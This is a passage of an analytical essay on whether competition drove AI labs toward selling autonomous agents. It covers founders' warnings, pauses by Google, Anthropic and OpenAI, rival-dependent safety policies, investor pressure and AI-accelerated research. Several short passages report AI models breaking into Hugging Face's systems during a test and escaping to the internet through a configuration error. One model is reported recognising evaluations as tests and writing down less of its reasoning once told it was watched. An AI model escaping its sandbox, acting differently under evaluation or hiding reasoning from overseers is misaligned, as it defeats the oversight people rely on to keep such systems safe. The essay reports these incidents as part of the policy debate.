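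xAI did not technically break the letter's terms, because its first model, Grok-1, was weaker than GPT-4 by the company's own figures. But starting another AI company doesn't usually help slow the industry down, and OpenAI's supporters could reasonably suspect that Musk wanted time to catch up. Hagy (2023) observed that Musk and Altman agreed that AI could wipe out humanity, and took that to be why they were racing each other to build a safe superintelligent AI.

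The letter was about the pace of AI development and contained no request that companies avoid autonomous products, so SpaceXAI did not go against it by releasing Grok Bot three years later.

### Hassabis and Suleyman

Hassabis also warned mainly about AI in general and about the pace of development. In January 2023 he told *Time* that he advised against moving fast and breaking things, once Facebook's motto. On *60 Minutes* in April 2025, he worried about bad actors misusing AI and about whether people could keep control of systems as they became more autonomous and powerful. The worry about control concerns autonomy, but Google had already shown its agents Mariner and Jules by then, and he was describing a problem to solve.

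Of the five, Suleyman wrote most directly about autonomy as a danger. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar, he argued that governments and companies must find ways to contain AI and synthetic biology, and listed autonomy among four features that make this hard. Yet in the same year he proposed a new test of machine intelligence, which an AI would pass by turning $100,000 into $1 million with little human help. In an interview that September, he predicted that people would soon give an AI a general goal and let it use whatever tools it had.

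He joined Microsoft in March 2024 to run its consumer AI division. A year later the division launched Copilot Actions, which could book tickets and make reservations on the web. In November 2025 he set out a plan for what he called humanist superintelligence, AI that would work within limits and without a high degree of autonomy. His position seems consistent if he objects only to open-ended autonomy, since an assistant that books a table has very little of it. That distinction will be harder to maintain as agents take on longer tasks.

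### Agents from the start

Several of these companies were trying to build agents long before they had any to sell. DeepMind became known for reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error, guided by a reward. In 2015 its researchers described a system that had learned to play 49 Atari games from the pixels and the score. DeepMind (2016) then released DeepMind Lab, a three-dimensional world for developing and testing agents, and suggested that intelligence might be easier to develop there.

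OpenAI had the same ambition. In the technical goals it published that June, OpenAI (2016) proposed to measure progress by how well an agent could achieve its user's goals in a wide range of environments. One goal was a household robot. Another was an agent that could carry out a complex task described in ordinary language and ask for clarification if the request was ambiguous. That description fits Operator fairly well. Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman, Altman and Musk signed the document.

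OpenAI attempted computer use that December, nearly eight years before Anthropic released it. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI's Universe platform gave an agent the pixels on a screen and let it respond with keystrokes and mouse clicks. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's OpenAI unveils new virtual playground to train computers* reported that the platform would include a thousand environments, and quoted OpenAI as wanting an agent to "use a computer like a human does".

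Wanting to build a harmless research agent that plays Atari games is different from wanting to give millions of people an agent with access to their email. But it is hard to argue that competition in the 2020s pushed OpenAI or DeepMind towards an idea they would otherwise have rejected. At most, competition affected when they sold agents and how carefully they did it.

### The case for taking part

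Many founders justified taking part by arguing that powerful AI was coming anyway and that a careful company should help build it. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows Altman making this argument to Musk in May 2015, before OpenAI existed. He wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Musk had similar fears, and Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes him as writing in 2016 that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won.

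Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI, makes the same case for itself. kouteiheika, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, quoted Anthropic's description of its position as "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company would rather have safety-focused labs at the frontier than leave it to developers who care less about safety. The commenter was unimpressed, and thought the real danger was that the rich and powerful would monopolise AI. Anthropic also made a technical argument in its 2023 essay, that the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems near human level and that some safety methods work only on large models. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI similarly claimed that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

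The justification for taking part assumes that staying out would make little difference to whether powerful AI arrives, since otherwise staying out would be the careful choice. It also assumes that joining can make a real difference to how powerful AI turns out, since otherwise there would be no point. These assumptions are in tension, but both can be true if agents will arrive regardless and their safety is still undecided. In that case a founder can accept Critch's description of the industry and still have a good reason to take part.

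In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the 2023 essay, Matuschak found the essay unpersuasive on both counts because it did not discuss the "enormous net incentives to accelerate" that founders, funders and employees would face, or explain why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. According to a summary of *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. It later released models, such as Claude 3 Opus, that it described as advancing the frontier. If the post is right, Anthropic went back on a commitment about the pace of AI development.

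The argument can also add to the competition it is meant to improve. Altman and Musk started OpenAI partly because they distrusted Google, former OpenAI employees started Anthropic, and Musk started xAI to compete with OpenAI. Each time, worry about who would build powerful AI led to another company building it. Critch's control loop worked through lost business, while this one works through conscience, so it could affect even people who don't care about money.

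### Meta, the less cautious company

If caution had made much difference, a company whose leaders felt little of it should have behaved differently. Meta is the best example of such a company. In 2017 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called talk of AI doomsday "pretty irresponsible", and Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the idea of an AI takeover preposterous. No senior Meta executive signed that year's statement on extinction.

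In 2026 Zuckerberg's and Musk's companies released personal agents, Muse and Grok Bot, four weeks apart. The two products closely resemble each other, even though the founders had publicly disagreed about the dangers of AI. This is useful evidence that different participants reach the same outcome, but it is only one comparison, and Zuckerberg had become somewhat more cautious by then, acknowledging in 2025 that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns.

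Anthropic, probably the most cautious of the large labs, was the first to offer computer use, and Meta took almost two more years to launch an agent. This order counts against the idea that reckless companies pushed careful ones into building agents. Meta may have been late because its models were behind, but Anthropic still can't have been reacting to an agent from Meta, though it may have been worried about OpenAI or Google.

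### Pressure, belief or marketing

A founder whose later conduct doesn't match his warnings may have been sincerely cautious but given in to pressure, or he may have believed that a careful company should take part. His caution may also have been weak, or useful mainly as marketing. More than one of these can be true of the same person, and public statements don't distinguish them well. For example, Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Altman wanted people to see OpenAI as "the most responsible company", which he would want whether he was sincere or thinking only of sales.

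Private statements from before there was anything to sell are better evidence. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI has published, Altman proposed to Musk that the new organisation's bylaws should require its board's consent before it released any technology that might endanger humanity. It would be odd to propose such a restriction purely for publicity, but Altman was recruiting a wealthy backer who was known to worry about AI, so he had a reason to please Musk. Together with Altman's message from May that year, the email suggests that he at least began by believing that a careful company should take part.

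Showing that pressure overrode caution would take internal records of managers who thought an agent was not ready, learned of a rival's plans, and released it early. The best place to look is OpenAI between November 2023 and January 2025, when it abandoned Altman's limit on planning. If its safety tests had improved enough to justify the change, the limit worked as a temporary limit should. Pressure is the better explanation if staff still had the same objections and a competitor's launch prompted the change.

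A founder who sincerely believes in taking part should sometimes act on his caution even when it hurts his company. He might hold back a model that is ahead of anything on the market, as Anthropic did with its first Claude in 2022, or support rules that bind his own company too. If his caution is marketing, he should drop it when it starts to hurt the business, and he should sound less worried in private messages than in speeches. Several of the founders called for a slowdown in 2026, and their response if that position starts to lose them customers would help show whether they meant it.

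### How much their agreement proves

The argument that the move to agents is a RAAP relied on the labs converging on agents despite their founders' caution. Most of that support disappears if the founders wanted agents all along. A RAAP would have brought the industry to agents even with different people in charge, and the fact that founders who wanted agents built them is little evidence that founders who didn't would have done the same.

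Invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose a lab whose founder wants agents has a 90% chance of building them without competitive pressure and a 95% chance with it. If the lab builds agents, the odds that it was under pressure rise by a factor of 95/90, or about 1.06. Now suppose a lab whose founder opposes agents has a 10% chance of building them without pressure and a 60% chance with it. If that lab builds them, the odds rise sixfold. Even five labs with enthusiastic founders, counted as separate pieces of evidence about the same pressure, would together raise the odds by a factor of only about 1.3.

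Several of the founders said they feared a race and then took part in one. If they were sincere, this suggests that competition affected how fast their companies moved, even if it didn't determine what they built.

Some people object to autonomy itself, but they don't seem to run frontier labs. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, spoke at the same TED conference as Altman and warned that agents were where everything could go wrong. He later founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to develop AI without goals of its own. Perhaps investors would never have funded a frontier lab with that aim, in which case competition for money keeps opponents of autonomy from running one. Or perhaps people who distrust agents prefer other work.

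## What happens when one company slows down or stays out?

When a leading AI company has slowed down, its rivals have generally kept going, and it has resumed or followed them within weeks or months. This fits Critch's example of a group walking to a restaurant, in which a straggler rejoins the others as they keep walking. But most of the known cases involve a chatbot, a model or a training run. No frontier lab seems to have kept a finished agent off the market for long, so these cases are better evidence about competition between labs in general than about agents.

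| Who held back | What | How long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | LaMDA, a chatbot | May 2021 to February 2023 | OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google announced its own chatbot 68 days later |
| Anthropic | The first Claude | Mid-2022 to March 2023 | Claude came out three and a half months after ChatGPT |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About a week, February 2025 | Anthropic released it together with Claude Code |
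| Anthropic | Mythos-class models | February to June 2026 | A Chinese model nearly matched their hacking skill by October |
| OpenAI | Some training of its newest models | Two weeks in summer 2026, then 11 days from 20 September | OpenAI launched Dots during the second pause |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks from November 2026 | The delay is not over |

### Two chatbots before ChatGPT

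Google announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021. The company worried about false and offensive answers and let the public try only a very limited version. Two of LaMDA's engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left that year to found Character.AI, which opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google then announced Bard, which ran on a version of LaMDA, and opened it to the public in March 2023.

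Anthropic had a working Claude by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it feared setting off a race. By some accounts, OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT because it had heard that Anthropic had a chatbot. If so, Anthropic gave up its lead without reducing the pressure on anyone to release, because companies react to what they think a rival is about to do.

Google and Anthropic both abandoned their caution within four months of ChatGPT's release, so the process recovered quickly once ChatGPT was out. The delay before that release fits the process reading less well. Eighteen months passed between Google's announcement of LaMDA in May 2021 and the release of ChatGPT. Google's caution could have delayed public chatbots by at most that long, and perhaps by less, because Google may not have had a usable product when it announced LaMDA. It may still have accounted for much of the eighteen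 months. Anthropic's caution can have delayed public chatbots by only a few months, because OpenAI was close behind by then.

### Models that Anthropic held back

In February 2025, a safety concern briefly delayed an agent. Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says that he ordered more tests even though rivals were rushing out models and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at over $61 billion. After almost a week, the testers concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared. Anthropic released it along with the preview of Claude Code, so the most popular coding agent perhaps came out a week late. Amodei called the decision painful, which suggests he felt that even a week's delay could hurt the company.

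Anthropic held back its Mythos-class models for much longer. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), it first had them in February 2026. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at breaking into software, but gave it only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. It put a model of the same class on general sale in June, once it had stronger safeguards. Amodei later wrote that the delay had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He was defending Anthropic against a critic, and nobody outside the company can check how large the lead was. By October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

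The restraint doesn't appear to have hurt Anthropic much. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that Anthropic told investors its annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, while OpenAI's investors were complaining that their company was growing more slowly. Anthropic might have earned more by releasing Mythos in February, but a frontier lab can evidently hold back its best model for four months and keep its position in the market. Anthropic kept selling agents in the meantime, so this case isn't evidence of what would happen to a lab that stopped.

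### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, during an internal test, several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gave a second reason for concern, early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might cross the company's critical threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Altman said the field would have to agree on shared standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. According to 刘, he added that new models were still coming soon and that the pause would affect later ones.

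*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after incidents of its own. OpenAI had less to lose from its own pause because its closest rival had partly stopped too. Other companies kept releasing agents. SpaceXAI had released Grok Bot a week before OpenAI's announcement, and Meta released Muse three weeks after it.

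In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI also decided to delay a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, quotes the company's head of safety systems saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance that against unauthorised behaviour.

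Persistence is much of what makes an agent useful, so this case comes closest to a lab holding back an agent for being too autonomous. OpenAI was willing to slow down its models, but it still launched Dots, a new agent that ran on them, the day after it announced the delay.

Doubts about safety didn't always stop a release either. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), OpenAI released the original Astra even though outside testers had told the company that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe. The model recognised their tests as tests about half the time, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning after they told it that someone was reading.

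### The six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a large amount of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the new model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, though no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he concedes in his notes to the essay that smaller-scale research is continuing and will make up part of the lost time. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

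Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that the only evidence for the original and new dates comes from Anthropic's own documents. The company had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors in a securities filing of 26 October. The blogger still believes that Anthropic did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, suggested that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining one set of models and be using its computers for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway.

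Even if the delay is genuine, it may change little. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, added the 42-day delay to its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5–7% of its length. The forecasters assumed that research and development would continue during the delay, and they suspect the estimate is slightly too low.

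The same model gives much larger effects for a waiting period, during which a lab may not use a new AI model for research on its successors. Anthropic is trying this for 14 days at a time. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept to the rule throughout a rapid takeoff in AI abilities, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The delay is longer than a single wait presumably because the rule applies again to each new AI model, whereas the pretraining delay happens once.

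These forecasts depend on some strong assumptions. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026), who built a variant of the model, explains that both versions assume computing power grows by about 180% a year, regardless of how AI progresses. The original also assumes that AI's research taste, its judgement about which experiments are worth running, improves very quickly. In the variant, the part of research taste that is hard to measure improves at a sixth of that rate, and AI that outperforms top experts arrives in February 2029, instead of June 2027 at the faster rate. If research taste improves slowly, labs can do less to make up for a late pretraining run by having AI find better methods, so a six-week delay might set them back by more than three days.

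The forecast is about dangerous capabilities, whereas the question here is whether labs sell agents. Anthropic could lose all six weeks and still sell Claude Code throughout.

### If the first mover had stayed out

Anthropic concluded in a June 2026 report, according to Fudan University's summary, that a lab pausing alone would fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its safety aims. Such a belief can be partly self-fulfilling, since each lab keeps going because it expects the others to.

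The launch dates for computer use give a rough estimate of how much delay one company would have caused by staying out. Anthropic released it first, Google showed Project Mariner 50 days later, and OpenAI launched Operator 93 days after Anthropic's release. If Anthropic had never offered computer use and the other dates had stayed the same, the first product of this kind would have appeared 50 days later. If Google or OpenAI had stayed out instead, there would have been no delay. In general, if the other companies' dates are fixed, a company that stays out delays the first launch only if it would have been first, and only by its lead over the next company.

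Mariner was a prototype, so if the outcome has to be a product ordinary customers could buy, the relevant gap is the roughly three months between Anthropic and OpenAI.

The dates probably wouldn't have stayed the same. A launch shows rivals that a product is possible and that people want it, and it gives them a reason to hurry. Amodei admits as much about leading in general when he writes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The calculation therefore needs one more quantity for each follower, the number of days by which Anthropic's launch brought its own launch forward:

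delay = the smallest value, among the followers, of (days behind Anthropic + days gained from Anthropic's launch)

Nobody knows how much Anthropic's launch sped up either company, so the figures in this example are invented. If it made Google 30 days faster and OpenAI 60 days faster, then without it Google would have launched after 80 days and OpenAI after 153, so the delay would be 80 days. If it made Google 120 days faster instead, Google would have needed 170 days, so OpenAI would have launched first and the delay would be 153 days. The true delay could therefore be several times the seven weeks Google actually took, but it can't exceed the time the fastest remaining company would have needed.

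Google probably didn't build Mariner from nothing in 50 days, which suggests that it had started before Anthropic's launch and gained only modestly from it. But if Anthropic had closed down, its engineers, customers and computing power would have gone to other companies, and one of them might have launched sooner.

### How soon could others replace a missing leader?

A single American lab would be easy to replace. If its rivals are rarely more than a few months behind, one of them would soon match its best model.

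Open-weight models show what might happen if all the leading American labs stopped. Anyone can download and run these models, and the best are mostly Chinese. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. The article adds two months because American labs often use their best models internally before releasing them. If the Chinese labs kept up their pace, they would take seven to nine months to reach the point where the Americans had stopped. GLM-5.3 similarly took about eight months, counting from February, to come close to Mythos in hacking.

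However, Chinese labs keep up that pace partly by following American ones. ChinaTalk compares them to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. They train on the outputs of American models, which is known as distillation, and they buy training data at a lower price a few months after the leaders have paid full price. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that American labs have 16 times as much computing power and that this alone should put them about 13 months ahead. It thinks distillation closes about half of that gap. Without American labs to follow, the replacement might take more than a year.

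Chinese labs appear to have followed American labs most closely in coding agents, according to ChinaTalk. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese companies had run 16 million exchanges with its models to copy their abilities. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million and concentrated on coding agents. In September Anthropic described a campaign of 151 million exchanges by Alibaba that targeted software engineering and long tasks. An American lab can hide its model's reasoning, but a developer who uses the model still sees which tools it calls and in what order, which is much of what someone needs to learn to build a rival agent.

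This weakens the evidence from the Chinese agents in the catalogue by Staufer and colleagues, which include products from MiniMax and Alibaba. If these two companies learned from Claude how an agent should behave, they are less independent of Anthropic than they look. They still chose to build agents, but they may have needed Anthropic to build one first.

### Companies that stayed out

Three organisations with well-known founders chose not to sell AI agents, at least at first.

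Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, after leaving OpenAI. The company announced that it would sell nothing before its first product, a safe superintelligence. By April 2025 investors valued it at $32 billion, though it had no product. In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the plan might change, either because development could take a long time or because it would be useful for people to see powerful AI in the world. The company has never opposed agents on principle, and its superintelligence might well be an agent.

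Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. That October the company released its first product, Tinker, which it sells to developers who want to adapt open-weight models for their own purposes. Those purposes can include building agents.

Only LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, rejects the agent design itself. Its proposed "Scientist AI" would take no actions. It would form theories to explain what it observes, and answer questions by estimating how probable each answer is. One intended use is as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action causes harm, and a separate rule would block the action if that chance was too high. LawZero's plan thus allows for other companies continuing to build agents.

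Some individuals have also moved to companies that sell agents. Daniel Gross, another co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, left for Meta in mid-2025, a little over a year before Meta launched Muse. In January 2026 three senior researchers, two of them co-founders, left Thinking Machines Lab and returned to OpenAI. Money or personal disagreements may explain these moves just as well as an interest in agents. Still, an organisation can stay out of a market while some of its people leave to work in it, as Google's engineers did with chatbots, though in the other direction.

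### Could anything count against the claim?

These three organisations are counterexamples to the claim that everyone who develops advanced AI ends up selling agents. But Critch's definition requires only that the rest of the group carry on when one member drops out, as walkers can still reach a restaurant after one of them goes home. So far, the three have not stopped the rest of the industry from moving to agents.

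That reply is fair, but it makes the process reading too easy to defend. If companies that build agents support the reading, and those that don't only show that abstaining makes no difference, then no company's behaviour could count against the reading.

A company's choice to join or abstain is informative only if the company could have filled one of the main roles, which requires a model near the frontier and customers who would buy an agent. None of the three had both by the end of 2025. We would expect the market to go on without them whether competition or ordinary demand was driving it, so their absence supports neither explanation. For the same reason, a small start-up's decision to build an agent is poor evidence of convergence.

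The open-weight lag suggests that about 14 months is a reasonable time limit for testing whether the move to agents is a robust agent-agnostic process. If the leader in some kind of agent withdrew and nobody had replaced it by then, the industry's course would have depended on that company. It would also count against the process reading if several rivals withdrew because the leader had.

By this standard, the process may not have been robust when Google held back LaMDA, which could have delayed public chatbots by up to 18 months. Few companies could build one at the time. Anthropic's restraint a year later made a difference of a few months at most. Whether an industry continues on course without its leader depends on how many companies are close behind, and in AI that number has grown. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has tried a real test, which would be to take a successful agent off the market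 for a year while rivals kept selling theirs.

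## What keeps the companies moving in the same direction?

The move to agents probably began because every lab could see the same technical opportunity, and competition has since made it more damaging for a company to change course. A shared opportunity doesn't meet the last of the four tests, which requires a control loop, because it can lead every company in the same direction without harming one that goes elsewhere.

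Suppose a hypothetical lab earns $10 billion a year from its chatbot and could earn another $5 billion from agents. If customers want agents in addition to chatbots, a lab that doesn't sell agents forgoes the $5 billion but keeps its $10 billion, and it can continue that way indefinitely. If customers abandon chatbots for rivals' agents, the $10 billion shrinks too, and it shrinks faster as more rivals sell agents. So competition can drive the loop only if staying out of agents costs a lab more when its rivals sell them.

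### Customers and capital

Anthropic described this kind of pressure in a draft prospectus for its planned share sale, which Wang and Soni (2026) report on in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. The company wrote that new models drive customers' usage, and therefore revenue, and called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". It released a new version of its Opus model that September, ten days after Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down.

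Customers do seem to notice when a lab's models fall behind. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which the blogger thezvi considers slow by the company's standards and attributes to a run of unpopular models while OpenAI's Astra was impressing people. But a company growing that fast is hardly in danger. Anthropic was also selling agents throughout, so its customers were reacting to the quality of its products rather than a lack of agents.

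Anthropic's obligations to suppliers may put more pressure on it. On 10 November 2026 it disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due by the end of September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* reports that Anthropic must make many of these payments regardless of how much of the capacity it uses. Its income, however, depends mostly on how much customers use its models. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that if Anthropic grows more slowly than it expects, it could run short of cash and become more likely to default. An agent queries its model many times to complete one task, so a company that charges by use and has already committed to paying for the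 computers has a reason to favour agents.

These debts better explain why Anthropic would find it hard to stop selling agents than why it started. It released computer use in October 2024. Its revenue that year was about $0.4 billion, judging by the twelvefold growth to $4.6 billion in 2025 that The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports. Nobody would have let a company with that revenue sign for $900 billion of computing. A fall in revenue from any cause would also make the debts harder to pay, even if Anthropic had no rivals.

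Labs compete for investors as well as customers. When Anthropic first filed to go public, in June 2026, some analysts argued that listing before OpenAI could be decisive, because investors might not be willing to fund two such large offerings at once (Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*). Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned that Anthropic's lead could be short-lived, since Google was planning to raise $80 billion for its own AI infrastructure. A lab that couldn't show investors a growing business would presumably raise less money. Yet investors valued Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion when it had no product, so they don't always punish a company for staying out of the market.

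The rivals also pay one another. According to Observer, Google and Microsoft were among the partners due to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares privately. CNA reports that Anthropic has committed up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX, whose AI division makes Grok Bot. When Anthropic's agents win a customer from one of these companies, some of the money may return to it as payment for computing or through a rise in the value of its Anthropic shares. This makes falling behind less damaging, at least for companies that own a lot of computers.

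### Agents that help to build the next model

A lab without agents would miss out on their help with its own research. Much of the work of building a model is writing code, running experiments and finding out why they failed, and coding agents can do part of it. If agents help a lab produce a better model sooner, that model makes a better agent, which speeds up work on the next model. Even if it kept all its customers, a lab without agents would fall further behind each year.

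The best measurement of this effect comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but this estimate is very uncertain.

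These figures allow a rough estimate of the penalty for abstaining. At double speed, Anthropic makes two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. Without the 80% of the acceleration that comes from AI, it would make 1.2 years' worth. The accelerated lab reaches that point after 7.2 months, so a lab that started level with it but had no help from AI would be 4.8 months behind by the end of the year. In general, if *s* is the speed-up,

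months lost per year = 12 × 0.8 × (*s* − 1) / *s*

At METR's low estimate of 1.3, the lab would lose about two months a year, and at its high estimate of 3, it would lose more than six. The loss accumulates, so at the central estimate the lab would be almost ten months behind after two years. The leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so a lab that far behind would no longer be at the front.

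METR's central estimate rests mainly on an index of test scores that Anthropic maintains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's earlier figure was 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included unreleased Anthropic models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that on public models alone, one could still argue that the rate had not changed apart from a jump with Mythos. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because an individual's gains don't speed up a whole company to the same degree.

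The index may overstate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Others also cannot easily check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". So Anthropic, at least, believes rivals could gain by learning how it uses AI in research.

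METR had no lab without agents to compare with Anthropic. A lab could also get most of the gain in research speed without selling an agent, and Anthropic had kept the models behind the latest acceleration to itself. Faster research therefore gives a lab a strong reason to build coding agents, a weaker reason to sell them, and almost no reason to make something like Muse, which handles household tasks.

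The timing is also a problem for this explanation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* dates the period when coding agents began to write whole files for the company's researchers to 2025–2026, after Anthropic had already released computer use. Labs may have anticipated the benefit, but the loop seems to have become strong only after the move to agents was under way.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

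Anthropic once promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The promise could in principle have taken the company out of the race, but Anthropic dropped it on 24 February 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It admitted that this situation had not yet arisen.

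The policy now ties some of Anthropic's promises to what its competitors do. If Anthropic has a clear lead in highly capable models, it will delay them until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risks, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will at least match their protections and delay its own models until it can make one too. If a single competitor adopts a better protection that would cost Anthropic about as much or less, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay anything. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay when a close rival has weak protections, which is the situation that prompted the change.

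OpenAI had adopted a looser version of the same idea ten months earlier, in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. The framework allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that adjusting would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

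Rules like these can let one lab be less careful because another has been careless. They can also make a lab more careful, since Anthropic has to tighten its protections if all its competitors tighten theirs. The rules keep companies close together but don't determine whether the group becomes safer or more reckless.

Anthropic's change of policy is the clearest documented case of a lab giving up an unusual restriction and naming its rivals as the reason. Fortune (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training while competitors pressed ahead. The change looks like the correction of a deviation, but the deviation had not yet hurt Anthropic. The old promise hadn't kept it from selling agents either, since it released both computer use and Claude Code while the promise was in force.

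These clauses may soon matter more. Anthropic's working definition of a highly capable model is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. In November, Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thought the company had probably already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended filing that month, Anthropic told investors that none of its current models had been found to exceed the threshold but that the company might reach it soon, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*.

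### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the registration statement that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public. It included 93 pages of risks, several of which KSAT quotes in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). The company warned that, now that its models contribute to its own research, AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". It also cited concerns that advanced AI could be catastrophic without enough safeguards, particularly if people "allowed [it] to operate with a high degree of autonomy", which is much of what Anthropic's customers pay for.

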